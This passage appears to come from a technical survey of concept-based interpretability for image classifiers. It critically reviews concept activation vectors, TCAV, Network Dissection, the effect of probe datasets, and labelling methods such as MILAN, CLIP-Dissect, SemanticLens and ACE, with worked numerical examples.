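Pahde and colleagues added concepts to pictures themselves so that they could compare directions with a known answer. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in ISIC 2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group in a collection for estimating bone age. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a beak of a certain shape and colour, with all other parts chosen at random. For every picture, they could then compute the true direction as the change in activations when they added or removed the concept.

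In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and for all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's direction was. But the SVM was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it, as one would expect from the two-unit example. Pahde and colleagues measured this separation by the AUC, the probability that a random picture with the concept gets a higher response than a random picture without it.

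These tests favour the difference of means in two ways. The true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept, which is the kind of quantity this method estimates. Inserted timestamps also don't regularly appear with particular surroundings, as cars do with roads. The results are good evidence that the difference of means handles unrelated noise better, but they don't show how it performs when a concept almost always appears alongside something else.

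Pahde and colleagues also used the birds to test TCAV, because a network can recognise each class only by its defining part. They report how far the TCAV score for that part is from 0.5. With the difference of means, the score reached the maximum distance, 0.5, in VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, while classifier directions did worse. In a ResNet-18, every method reached 0.5. This measure ignores sign, so a score of 0, meaning that the defining part always counts against its class, is rated as highly as a score of 1. They also show examples in which an SVM direction gives a negative result for a wing that defines the class, so the choice of method can reverse the conclusion.

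They also retrained networks to ignore the timestamps by penalising sensitivity along the estimated direction. This tests the estimate, because a badly estimated direction would penalise the wrong thing. In VGG-16, the share of the decision that an attribution method assigned to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but only to 54% with the best classifier direction. The benefit was much smaller in the other networks. In ResNet-18, the share fell from 30% to 28%, and accuracy on pictures without timestamps fell from 84% to 76%.

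Pahde and colleagues recommend using classifier directions to decide whether a picture contains a concept, and the difference of means to measure or change a network's sensitivity to it. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be a poor choice for TCAV, which measures sensitivity.

### Different layers, different directions

Nicolson and colleagues studied three further ways a direction can fail to mean what its label suggests. Many of their tests use Elements, a dataset of computer-generated pictures with four objects each. Every object has a colour, shape and texture, and the classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles". A network has to recognise the properties to classify the pictures accurately, so the researchers know which concepts should matter for each class.

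First, a label can refer to different things in different layers. Let f map the activations a₁ of one layer to the activations a₂ of a later one. Nicolson and colleagues call two concept directions v₁ and v₂ consistent if f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂ for every picture, so that adding v₁ in the earlier layer has the same effect as adding v₂ in the later one. They prove that this is possible only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats with every step of v₁.

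Ordinary networks don't meet this condition. Suppose f sets negative activations to zero, and v₁ adds 2 to some activation. The output rises by 2 if the activation was 3 (from 3 to 5), but only by 1 if it was −1 (from 0 to 1), so no single v₂ equals both changes.

Nicolson and colleagues then measured the mismatch for "striped" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The usual CAVs were more consistent than random directions, and searching for the best possible v₂ reduced the mismatch further, but not to zero. The remaining mismatch is unsurprising, since the definition requires an exact match for every picture. It doesn't show that the layers represent different aspects of stripes, although Nicolson and colleagues think they probably do.

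The effect on TCAV scores matters more in practice. In Elements, "cross" seemed to raise the score for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next, although shape classifiers were over 93% accurate in both. In the ResNet-50, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones. A user who tested only one layer would have missed the conflict.

To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues counted the layers in which a concept's TCAV score is above the average score of random CAVs. If p is the share of such layers, the consistency score is |2p − 1|. It is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. With eight layers, a split of seven to one gives 0.75. The mean was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 96 combinations of concepts and classes in ImageNet. If each layer's result were a coin toss, the mean over eight layers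 would be about 0.27, so the layers mostly agree. But 23% of the consistency scores for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs for several layers, which reveals disagreements but gives the user no way to decide which layer to trust.

### Entanglement

A direction can also respond to a second concept. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAV for one concept entangled with another if every picture that shows the second concept gets a higher response than every picture that doesn't. Real pictures will rarely meet this condition, so Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the CAVs for different concepts and treat a high cosine similarity as a warning sign of entanglement.

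One experiment used networks trained on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture are equally likely. In the second, only triangles can be red, but they can also be other colours. In the third, all triangles are red and all red objects are triangles. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept trained with different random pictures. No method could separate the two concepts using pictures from the third version, because no picture shows one without the other.

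Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the second, "red" had a high score too. They consider the score for "red" misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles and so is unlikely to rely on colour.

But the high score for "red" might be correct. In the second dataset, every striped red object is a striped triangle, so a network could treat red as sufficient evidence for a triangle, and rely on shape for the other colours, without making a mistake. Testing the network on striped red squares would help to show whether it relies on red or whether the "red" direction partly encodes triangles. The TCAV score can't distinguish these explanations, since it would be high in both cases.

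Colours that exclude each other had CAVs with negative similarities, so the direction for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the network has built this reasoning into its activations. A simpler explanation is that the random pictures contain the other colours. Suppose a network has one unit for each of three colours, with no connection between them. The concept pictures for "red" contain only red objects, while the random pictures contain all three colours equally. The difference of means is then proportional to (2, −1, −1) for "red" and (−1, −1, 2) for "blue", which gives a cosine similarity of −0.5. With six colours it would be −0.2, and Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities in the version of Elements with six colours.

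In the ImageNet network, "field" was most similar to "grass" and "earth", and "sidewalk" to "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". The similarity between "sidewalk" and "hedge" may reflect the choice of example pictures, since many of the "hedge" pictures also showed a path or road. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and keeping in mind that a high TCAV score may come from an entangled concept. Such a check can only find entanglement between concepts that someone has thought to compare.

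### Directions tied to a position

Because a CAV for a convolutional layer has separate weights for each position, it may represent a concept in only one part of the picture. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV spatially dependent if pictures with the concept in one place always get a higher response than pictures with it in another. To look for this, they compute the CAV's spatial norms, which are the magnitudes of the weight vectors at each position. Where the norm is close to zero, the picture's content there has almost no influence on the TCAV score.

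They made CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right by restricting where striped objects appeared in the example pictures from Elements. For ImageNet, they greyed out either the middle or the edges of the pictures. In both cases, the largest norms were roughly where the concept had been. With unrestricted pictures, the norms averaged over 30 CAVs were even across the picture, but single CAVs for "striped" had uneven norms that varied with the random pictures. A user who computes just one CAV may therefore get a direction that happens to weight some part of the picture more heavily.

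Directions that encode a concept's position as well as the concept can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the CAV for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores of the CAV for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random CAVs. The network's sensitivity to stripes therefore depended on where they were. A preliminary test on a transformer found a similar but much smaller difference.

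Nicolson and colleagues recommend plotting the spatial norms. For concepts that can occur anywhere, the translation-invariant directions of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues avoid uneven weights. These directions would be unsuitable for a concept partly defined by position, such as a dark corner.

### The melanoma case

Nicolson and colleagues applied all three checks to a realistic problem. Yan and colleagues had used CAVs in work on diagnosing skin cancer, but their dataset isn't public, so Nicolson and colleagues built a similar system. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in the ISIC 2019 pictures, where it reached an AUC of 0.91. The concept pictures came from another collection, derm7pt, in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks. Nicolson and colleagues added labels for dark corners, dark borders and rulers, which shouldn't affect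 the diagnosis but might. For each concept, they used 70 pictures and trained 30 CAVs, each with a different set of negative pictures.

With random pictures as negatives, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate. When Nicolson and colleagues instead used pictures that the experts had labelled as lacking the feature, such as skin lesions with no streaks, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%. Accuracy for the corners, borders and rulers was between 80 and 90%.

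Atypical and irregular features had high TCAV scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the medical concepts had similar scores in all the layers tested. The scores for corners, borders and rulers were often not significant. Someone who saw only these results might well have concluded that the network relies on the same features as a doctor.

But the scores were much the same for both sets of negatives, even though some of the classifiers trained with random pictures did barely better than chance. Plausible scores are therefore poor evidence that the directions are right. The scores may agree because irregular streaks are a sign of melanoma, so the pictures that show them probably include more melanomas than either set of negatives. A direction that encoded only "looks like melanoma" would separate those pictures from the negatives a little better than chance, and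 a step along it would raise the score for melanoma.

When the "absent" pictures were used as negatives, concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar CAVs. The CAV for regular vascular structures (patterns of visible blood vessels) had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vascular structures and zero or negative similarities with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues think it arose because the opposite concepts had the same negative pictures. Both CAVs point from lesions without visible vessels to lesions with them, so both partly mean "vessels are visible".

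They conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can give meaningful TCAV scores. The low accuracy supports this more strongly than the similarity does, since a similarity of 0.11 is small and regular and irregular vessels do have something in common. A doctor would ask whether the network responds to the irregularity, and the "absent" pictures seem to be the wrong comparison for that question. One would instead compare irregular vessels directly with regular ones, as in a relative CAV.

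The CAVs for corners and borders seemed more trustworthy. In the earlier layers, the norms for "dark corners" were high in the corners, but those for "dark borders" were high only at the top. Nicolson and colleagues therefore randomly flipped the example pictures and retrained the CAVs. Accuracy improved for all three of these concepts, and their TCAV scores became significant in more layers, although the norms for dark borders hardly changed.

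The results were still inconclusive. The network may be sensitive to dark corners, but the scores varied widely between CAVs. Rulers seemed to count in favour of melanoma in one layer and against it in a later one. The classifiers for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either layer.

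## What the choice of probe dataset decides

A network can get different labels when a researcher changes only the probe pictures. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained the network twice, once with the 19,733 pictures of ADE20k and once with the 10,103 pictures of Pascal, both of which are parts of Broden.

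Researchers ran Network Dissection, computed CAVs, and fitted a simple regression that predicts the network's answer from the concepts people had marked in each picture. For "hockey arena", the regression gave most weight to grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards when the probe dataset was ADE20k, but to playthings and roads when it was Pascal. For "corn field", dogs were among the top concepts only with Pascal.

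### Units with two names

Of the 512 units in the network's last layer before the class scores, 123 passed the IoU threshold of 0.04 with both datasets. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* reports that 60 of these got very different labels, but its supplement lists 69 individually, so 69 is probably correct. The other 54 got the same or a similar label, such as "car", "bed" or "snow".

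The supplement also gives the IoU of both labels on both datasets. Some examples:

| Unit | ADE20k label | IoU on ADE20k / Pascal | Pascal label | IoU on ADE20k / Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 / 0.000 | horse | 0.011 / 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 / 0.005 | bus | 0.000 / 0.279 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 / 0.000 | bicycle | 0.018 / 0.201 |
| 383 | bed | 0.069 / 0.010 | curtain | 0.064 / 0.079 |

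Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether these units are polysemantic. They found that both labels score above 0.04 on the same dataset for only seven of the 69 units, as "bed" and "curtain" do for unit 383, and concluded that polysemantic units don't explain the result.

This check is weaker than it looks, because a rare concept can't get a high IoU and the activation threshold changes with the dataset. Suppose a unit activates at 10 on horses, 5 on pool tables and almost 0 on everything else. In one dataset, horses cover 0.5% of the area, the same as the unit's mask, so the mask consists entirely of horses. In another, horses cover 0.01% and pool tables 0.6%. The threshold drops to 5, and the mask consists of 0.01% horses and 0.49% pool tables. The IoU is now 0.80 for "pool table" and only 0.02 for "horse", although the mask covers every horse. Unit 239 could behave this way despite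 its "horse" score of 0.011 on ADE20k.

The check also includes objects that the two datasets name differently. ADE20k has "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" where Pascal has "bus", "airplane" and "train". For 18 of the 69 units, the Pascal label is one of these three words, and its IoU on ADE20k is always exactly 0.000, presumably because no ADE20k picture carries that word. The different names don't explain why unit 257 became "tent", since Network Dissection could have chosen "autobus". But we can't tell from the zero whether the unit responds to buses in ADE20k. At least seven units are therefore polysemantic.

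Two different labels may also reflect the same visual feature. Washing machines and bicycles both have large circles, so a unit that responds to circles would get the label of whichever object is more common in the probe dataset. This could explain why some units' labels changed during retraining even though the units kept responding to similar shapes.

### Missing words and different annotators

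A unit can also get an odd label because the probe dataset lacks the right one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) describe a unit that seems to respond to shop windows in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*. ADE20k has no label for shop windows, so the unit was labeled "trade name", probably because shop windows often have one above them. When they added the missing concepts and used a segmentation model to outline them, the unit's formula included the new words and its IoU rose.

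La Rosa and Gilpin also examined a more extreme mismatch by using ADE20k to probe a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species. The concepts that best matched the units' highest activations included "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (0.22). They dismiss these matches as artefacts because the network never learned about either object. The association may still be real, since at least one unit responds strongly to pool tables in these pictures, perhaps because of their colour or smooth surface. But even an IoU eight times the usual threshold is not evidence that the network has learned the concept.

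Labels can change even when the pictures and the vocabulary stay the same. La Rosa and Gilpin labelled the 512 units of a ResNet18 scene classifier with formulas of up to three concepts. They used the ADE20k pictures and concept list both times, but took the outlines first from people and then from a segmentation model. For the units' highest activations, the two sets of labels shared only 56% of their concepts. Some differences were harmless, such as a unit labelled "CD player" with the human outlines and "video player" with the model's. But for 19% of the concepts, the two sets of labels named things that seldom or never appear in the same pictures.

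### How much labels vary by chance

A second sample of pictures from the same source would also change some labels, so the 69 units need a baseline. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't provide one, but Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this kind of variation on newer networks. They built many new datasets by drawing pictures at random from one probe dataset, allowing repeats and keeping the size the same. They labelled each unit again on each new dataset and recorded how often its most common label came up.

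| Network | Average share of runs with the most common label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 7.0 |

If a unit's most common label has a share p, two random runs give the unit the same label with a probability between p² and p. For the ResNet-50, this averages 63 to 79% across units. Between ADE20k and Pascal, the labels agreed for 44% of units, even though Ramaswamy and colleagues counted similar words as agreement and looked only at units that passed the threshold on both datasets. Changing the dataset therefore seems to have affected labels beyond chance, but the comparison is rough because the networks differ. For a network like the ConvNeXt, a difference in labels between two datasets would be very weak evidence that the dataset matters, since labels from one dataset are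 already unstable.

Rare concepts make this worse. Dogs appear in about 1,200 Pascal pictures (12.0%) but only about 100 ADE20k pictures (0.5%). Yan and colleagues derive bounds on the error of several scores, including the AUC. Under their bounds, with 95% confidence, the estimated AUC for "dog" is within 0.04 of its true value on Pascal but only within 0.14 on ADE20k, although ADE20k is almost twice as large. These are worst-case bounds, and the real errors are usually smaller.

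Base rates can also change explanations of whole classes. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) describes a test that kept the model and the concepts fixed and changed only the mix of colours in the probe dataset. Depending on the mix, standard methods made either red or green look more important. The paper's proposed method attaches an uncertainty to each estimate, and that uncertainty became large when one of the colours was missing. This is a sensible way to handle missing data because it warns users instead of giving them a confident wrong answer.

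### Two directions for one word

Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained one CAV on each dataset for each of 32 concepts that are reasonably common in both. The CAVs detected their concepts well in new pictures from the dataset they were trained on, with a mean AUC of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. Yet the two directions for the same concept were nearly orthogonal on average. The article gives their mean cosine similarity as 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in a table. The 32 values in the supplement range from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling" and average 0.0875, which supports the table.

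Two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the average for the same concept learned from two datasets is only slightly above chance. In their ResNet-50, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a much higher similarity of 0.535 between the directions for "countertop" and "toilet", two different concepts learned from the same dataset.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different distributions are responsible, and mention base rates. Their most striking example, "dog", isn't one of the 32 concepts, but "chair" is. Its base rates are similar (16.7% in ADE20k and 13.5% in Pascal), yet its two directions have a similarity of only 0.034, so base rates can't be the whole explanation. Missing labels can't be the cause either, because both datasets label all 32 concepts.

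A better explanation may be that the concept appears alongside different things in each dataset. In Pascal, pictures of bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else of the room, while ADE20k shows whole bedrooms. Pascal's pictures of tree farms also include people, unlike ADE20k's. A direction for a piece of furniture could therefore partly encode "indoors" if it was learned from ADE20k and "close to a person" if it was learned from Pascal. The pictures without the concept also differ between the datasets, which matters just as much for a classifier.

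The remaining possibility is that the classifiers would have differed anyway. Suppose two units always have nearly the same activation. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) then give nearly the same response to every picture and detect a concept equally well, but their cosine similarity is 0. With 512 partly redundant units, many such differences are possible. Ramaswamy and colleagues penalised large weights, which favours sharing the weight equally between redundant units. However, they chose the strength of the penalty by how well each classifier performed, so it may sometimes have been weak. The choice of random pictures adds further variation, and Wenkmann and Garreau found that this variation shrinks only gradually as the number of pictures grows.

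The obvious control is to split ADE20k into two random halves, train a CAV on each and compare the two CAVs. Neither the article nor the supplement reports this. A similarity of 0.9 between them would mean that the change of dataset explains the low values, while a similarity of 0.1 would mean that the low values are no evidence about the datasets. Without the control, we know that the directions differ but not how much of the difference is due to the change of dataset.

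Testing each direction on the other dataset's pictures would also help. A "chair" direction from ADE20k that finds the chairs in Pascal would be a good detector even if its cosine similarity to the Pascal direction were low, but the two directions could still give different TCAV scores.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first recognises the bed and uses it to recognise the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this can't be right if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. To test how hard each concept is to learn, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of an ImageNet-trained ResNet18 for every concept with more than ten examples.

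They measured success by average precision. To compute it, they ranked all pictures by the classifier's response, calculated the precision down to each picture that shows the concept, and averaged these values. Because precision depends on how common a concept or class is, they recalculated it as if every concept and scene class occurred in one of 365 pictures. The median was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. In a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

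These numbers look worse than they are, because precision is low when a concept is rare. At a base rate of 1 in 365, a classifier that finds 80% of the pictures with a concept and responds to 2% of the others has a precision of 10%. The comparison also favours the classes, since a whole network was trained to recognise them, while the concepts got only a linear classifier on top of a finished network, sometimes trained on barely more than ten examples. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried activations from a scene classifier and found no significant difference.

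The same pattern appears in individual explanations from an earlier method, which writes a prediction as a weighted sum of concept directions. For each of ten random classes, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to learn than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". The concept "cow" was an exception, scoring 63.7% while the class "pasture" scored only 19.2%.

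However, a network can recognise a class through concepts that are harder to recognise than the class itself. Suppose there are nine kinds of bathroom fixture, and each bathroom contains a random six of them. The network has one unit for each kind. A fixture raises its unit's activation by 1, and each unit has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each unit then distinguishes bathrooms with its fixture from bathrooms without it with an AUC of 76%. The network recognises bathrooms only by adding up the nine units. A bathroom raises the sum by 6, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only 3, so the network distinguishes bathrooms from rooms without fixtures with an AUC of 92%.

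A concept may be hard to learn and still contribute to the class, but the experiment does show that many directions are poor detectors of their concepts. For example, the explanation for "art gallery" includes "frame", whose direction scored 2.5%. Even if the class score depends on that direction, there is little reason to think it depends on frames.

### How many concepts people can use

To test whether people can use such explanations, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants on Mechanical Turk. Three groups saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones they saw in it. The page used these marks to compute scores for four scene classes, and participants then guessed which class the network had chosen. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

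| Explanation | Recall of concepts | Correct class | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the concept explanations, "correct class" means that the participant's marks gave the highest score to the class the network had chosen. It doesn't measure participants' own guesses. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which perfect marks would give the correct class, so every error comes from concepts that participants missed or wrongly marked.

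They conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage over examples, but the study is too small to be sure. With 25 people per group and standard deviations of 24 and 30 percentage points, the 4.8-point difference between 8 concepts and examples is compatible with anything from a 10-point disadvantage for concepts to a 20-point advantage. Still, people took longer with concepts, so concepts would need a clear advantage to be worth the effort.

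Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. Their experiment doesn't establish a sharp limit, since recall was already lower with 16 concepts than with 8, the share of correct classes hardly changed, and they did not test longer lists in this part of the study. The limit is based more on participants' preferences. When participants saw how simple and how accurate explanations with 4 to 64 concepts were, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. The limit applies to lists that explain a class, not to a single label for one unit.

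### Should probe pictures resemble the training pictures?

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset similar to the training data. To measure similarity, they retrained the scene classifier's last layer from scratch on the probe pictures to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 63.7% of pictures with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. For a bird classifier tested on pictures from the collection it was trained on, the figure was 89.3%.

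They call these figures strict upper bounds on how much of the model an explanation can capture. They aren't, because the original last layer uses the same activations and reproduces the answers perfectly. The new layer falls short because it has to learn from the probe pictures, and there may be too few of them. Pascal has about 28 pictures per scene class and ADE20k about 54, so dataset size could explain part of the difference between the two.

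The advice is good for anyone who wants to know what a unit responds to in normal use. Labels from similar pictures are more likely to hold for the pictures the network will see, so following the advice makes the association claim more reliable, and also the detection claim for pictures of that kind. In La Rosa and Gilpin's study, 100 participants rated how relevant the concepts in the bird classifier's labels were to its task. Labels from ADE20k scored 1.5 out of 5, and labels from bird pictures scored 4.3. These ratings measure only how plausible the labels seemed, so they don't show that the labels were correct.

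Probe pictures similar to the training data are much less useful for the meaning claim, because they contain the same accidental correlations. Yan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. One of its units seems to respond to cloudy areas of the lung, but actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If that hospital treats most of the severe cases, probe pictures from the same source will confirm the wrong label. Pictures from another hospital, with cloudy lungs but no markings, would reveal the error.

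A change of label between two datasets can therefore suggest that neither label is right. Unit 239, for example, probably doesn't stand for pool tables or for horses, and nobody would have suspected this from one dataset alone. A careful user would choose the label with pictures like the training data, then test it with pictures in which the concept appears alongside different things. Both steps are hard because few large collections have concept labels, and Ramaswamy and colleagues call for more such collections. La Rosa and Gilpin's segmentation model makes both steps easier because it can outline a concept in any collection of pictures, but its errors then become part of the labels.

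## Free-text labels and directions found without labels

Network Dissection and TCAV can only test for a concept after someone has outlined it in images or collected pictures of it. To avoid this, researchers can still label individual units but have a second model write the labels, or they can use an algorithm to find directions in the activations and name them afterwards. Recent work often combines the two.

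### Captions for a unit's strongest regions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a method that trains a model to write captions for units. MILAN represents a unit by the 15 pictures that activate it most, with the most strongly activated regions highlighted. To get training data, the researchers showed these sets of pictures for about 20,000 units from seven networks to people on Mechanical Turk. Three people per unit described what the highlighted regions had in common, which gave about 60,000 descriptions.

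The most probable caption for a set of regions is often vague, so MILAN chooses the caption d that maximizes log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d). Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe the regions E with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the unit. Suppose these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05 for "animals", but 0.05 and 0.001 for "grass near animals". The scores are −1.70 and −1.61, so the more specific caption scores higher even though people would use it half as often for these regions. Hernandez and colleagues show such a unit, which responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone.

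Researchers can also search free-text labels. Hernandez and colleagues did this to test whether networks still learn to recognise faces when all the faces in the training pictures are blurred. They searched the labels of 12 networks trained this way for words like "face" and "nose" and inspected the matches by hand. They found 142 units selective for faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the unblurred pictures.

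MILAN still needs human labels, in the form of captions instead of outlined concepts. It also makes mistakes when a unit responds to something unlike the training examples, such as describing brass instruments as "noodle dishes" and sea life as "similar color patterns". When the highlighted regions showed a crowd, it described the surroundings instead and wrote "athletes". Oikarinen and Weng (2022) found in *CLIP-Dissect* that a version of MILAN trained only on units from scene networks had more trouble with concepts such as spiders.

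### Matching activations with words

CLIP-Dissect needs no captions of units. It uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures paired with text from the internet. CLIP turns a picture or a text into a vector, and the inner product of two vectors tends to be high when the text fits the picture. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the inner product for every probe picture and every word in a list. This gives a matrix with one row per picture and one column per word.
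2. Run the network on the same pictures and record the unit's average activation on each.
3. Choose the word whose column best matches the unit's activations.

Suppose the list contains only "lamp", "oval" and "room", and the unit is the one from earlier sections that responds to lampshades and other pale ellipses. The table shows the inner products for four pictures, with CLIP's probability for each word as a percentage in brackets. To get the probabilities, we multiply each inner product by 10, exponentiate the result and divide by the sum of the exponentials in that row.

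| Picture | Unit's activation | lamp | oval | room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom with a white lampshade | 9 | 0.30 (35%) | 0.26 (23%) | 0.32 (42%) |
| Dining table with a plate | 8 | 0.14 (11%) | 0.30 (53%) | 0.26 (36%) |
| Office with a black desk lamp | 1 | 0.28 (37%) | 0.12 (7%) | 0.32 (55%) |
| Empty corridor | 0 | 0.16 (13%) | 0.14 (10%) | 0.34 (77%) |

The bedroom and the dining table activate the unit most. Multiplying the probabilities for these two pictures gives 0.037 for "lamp", 0.124 for "oval" and 0.151 for "room". "Room" scores highest, but it would score high for almost any unit. CLIP-Dissect corrects for this by dividing each product by its average over all units in the layer. If the layer's only other unit responds most to the office and the corridor, its products are 0.047 for "lamp", 0.008 for "oval" and 0.426 for "room". The ratios for the first unit are then 0.88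 for "lamp", 1.88 for "oval" and 0.52 for "room", so its label is "oval".

The result still depends on the word list. Without "oval", the same calculation gives 1.29 for "lamp" and 0.90 for "room", so the unit is labeled "lamp" again.

The real method uses the 20,000 most common English words and each unit's 100 most activating pictures. It gives each picture a weight w, which falls from 0.998 for the first picture to 0.97 for the hundredth, and replaces the probability p in the product with 1 − w + wp. If a word doesn't fit the first picture at all, its product is multiplied by 0.002. For the hundredth picture, the factor is 0.03. So a single odd picture can't rule out a word, and the strongest activations count most. Oikarinen and Weng labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection.

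CLIP-Dissect can label a unit correctly with a concept that no probe picture shows. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output units of the ResNet-50, whose correct labels are the names of ImageNet classes. They used probe pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs without dogs or birds. The method still named the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because the pictures that CLIP rated as slightly more heron-like also activated the units slightly more.

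Accuracy still depends on the choice of pictures. When the candidate labels were the 1,000 class names, the method labelled 95.0% of the output units correctly with ImageNet pictures, 70.5% with Broden and 46.2% with CIFAR-100.

CLIP-Dissect's tendency to go beyond the pictures can be a weakness when it labels hidden units. Oikarinen and Weng describe three units in the first layer of a ResNet-152. One probably detects stripes but was labeled "zebra". Another probably detects blue but was labeled "underwater", a mistake human annotators had also made. The third responds to white backgrounds, which CLIP-Dissect missed. The method averages each activation map, which discards where in the picture the unit responds, and CLIP's associations between stripes and zebras, or between blue and water, influence the label. The zebra label may well be a true association claim, since photographs of zebras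 contain stripes, but it is a poor description of what the unit responds to.

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) lists which labelling methods depend on a second black-box model. MILAN depends on its captioning model and CLIP-Dissect on CLIP, whereas Network Dissection needs neither. Someone who doubts a Network Dissection label can look up the outlines it was based on, but CLIP's score for how well a picture fits a word has no such record behind it.

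### Searching a network by text

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes SemanticLens, a method that uses CLIP or a similar model to make a whole network searchable. For every unit, SemanticLens collects the pictures that activate it most and crops each one to the part that contributed to the activation. It converts the crops into CLIP vectors and averages them, so each unit is represented by one point in CLIP's space. In the ImageNet experiments, about 30 crops per unit were enough for a stable average.

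To search for a concept, the user types a word or phrase, which CLIP also converts into a vector. SemanticLens takes the cosine similarity between each unit's vector and this one, subtracts the unit's similarity to a neutral vector, such as that of an empty text template, and returns the unit with the highest result. To label all the units, it compares each one with a fixed list of concepts and leaves the unit unlabelled if the best match is too weak. The user needs no labelled pictures for either task, but needs the list of concepts for labelling.

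A search without such a threshold will always return some unit, whether or not the network has learned the concept. Averaging can also hide a mixture of concepts. Suppose half of a unit's crops show horses, with the vector (1, 0), and half show carts, with the vector (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and its cosine similarity to either concept is only 0.71. If the phrase "horse and cart" has a vector halfway between the two, it matches the average perfectly, even if no crop shows both. Dreyer and colleagues provide a separate measure of how polysemantic a unit is, which should help users notice such cases.

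SemanticLens also works for directions other than single units, but the user must already have those directions. The following methods find them.

### Directions first, names later

ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations), which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, finds candidate concepts in ordinary pictures of a class. It cuts the pictures into segments of several sizes, enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture and runs the network on it. It then groups segments with similar activations and removes those that fit their group badly. For pictures of cars, one group might contain wheels and another pieces of road. TCAV then uses each group as a set of concept pictures and computes a direction and a score for that group.

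ACE doesn't require anyone to collect pictures of wheels, but someone still has to look at the group and decide to call it "wheel". The segmentation also limits what ACE can find, because a property of the whole picture, such as dim light, lacks the clear outline that a wheel has. A single segment on a plain background is an unusual input for a network trained on photographs, so it may produce different activations than the same object would in its normal surroundings.

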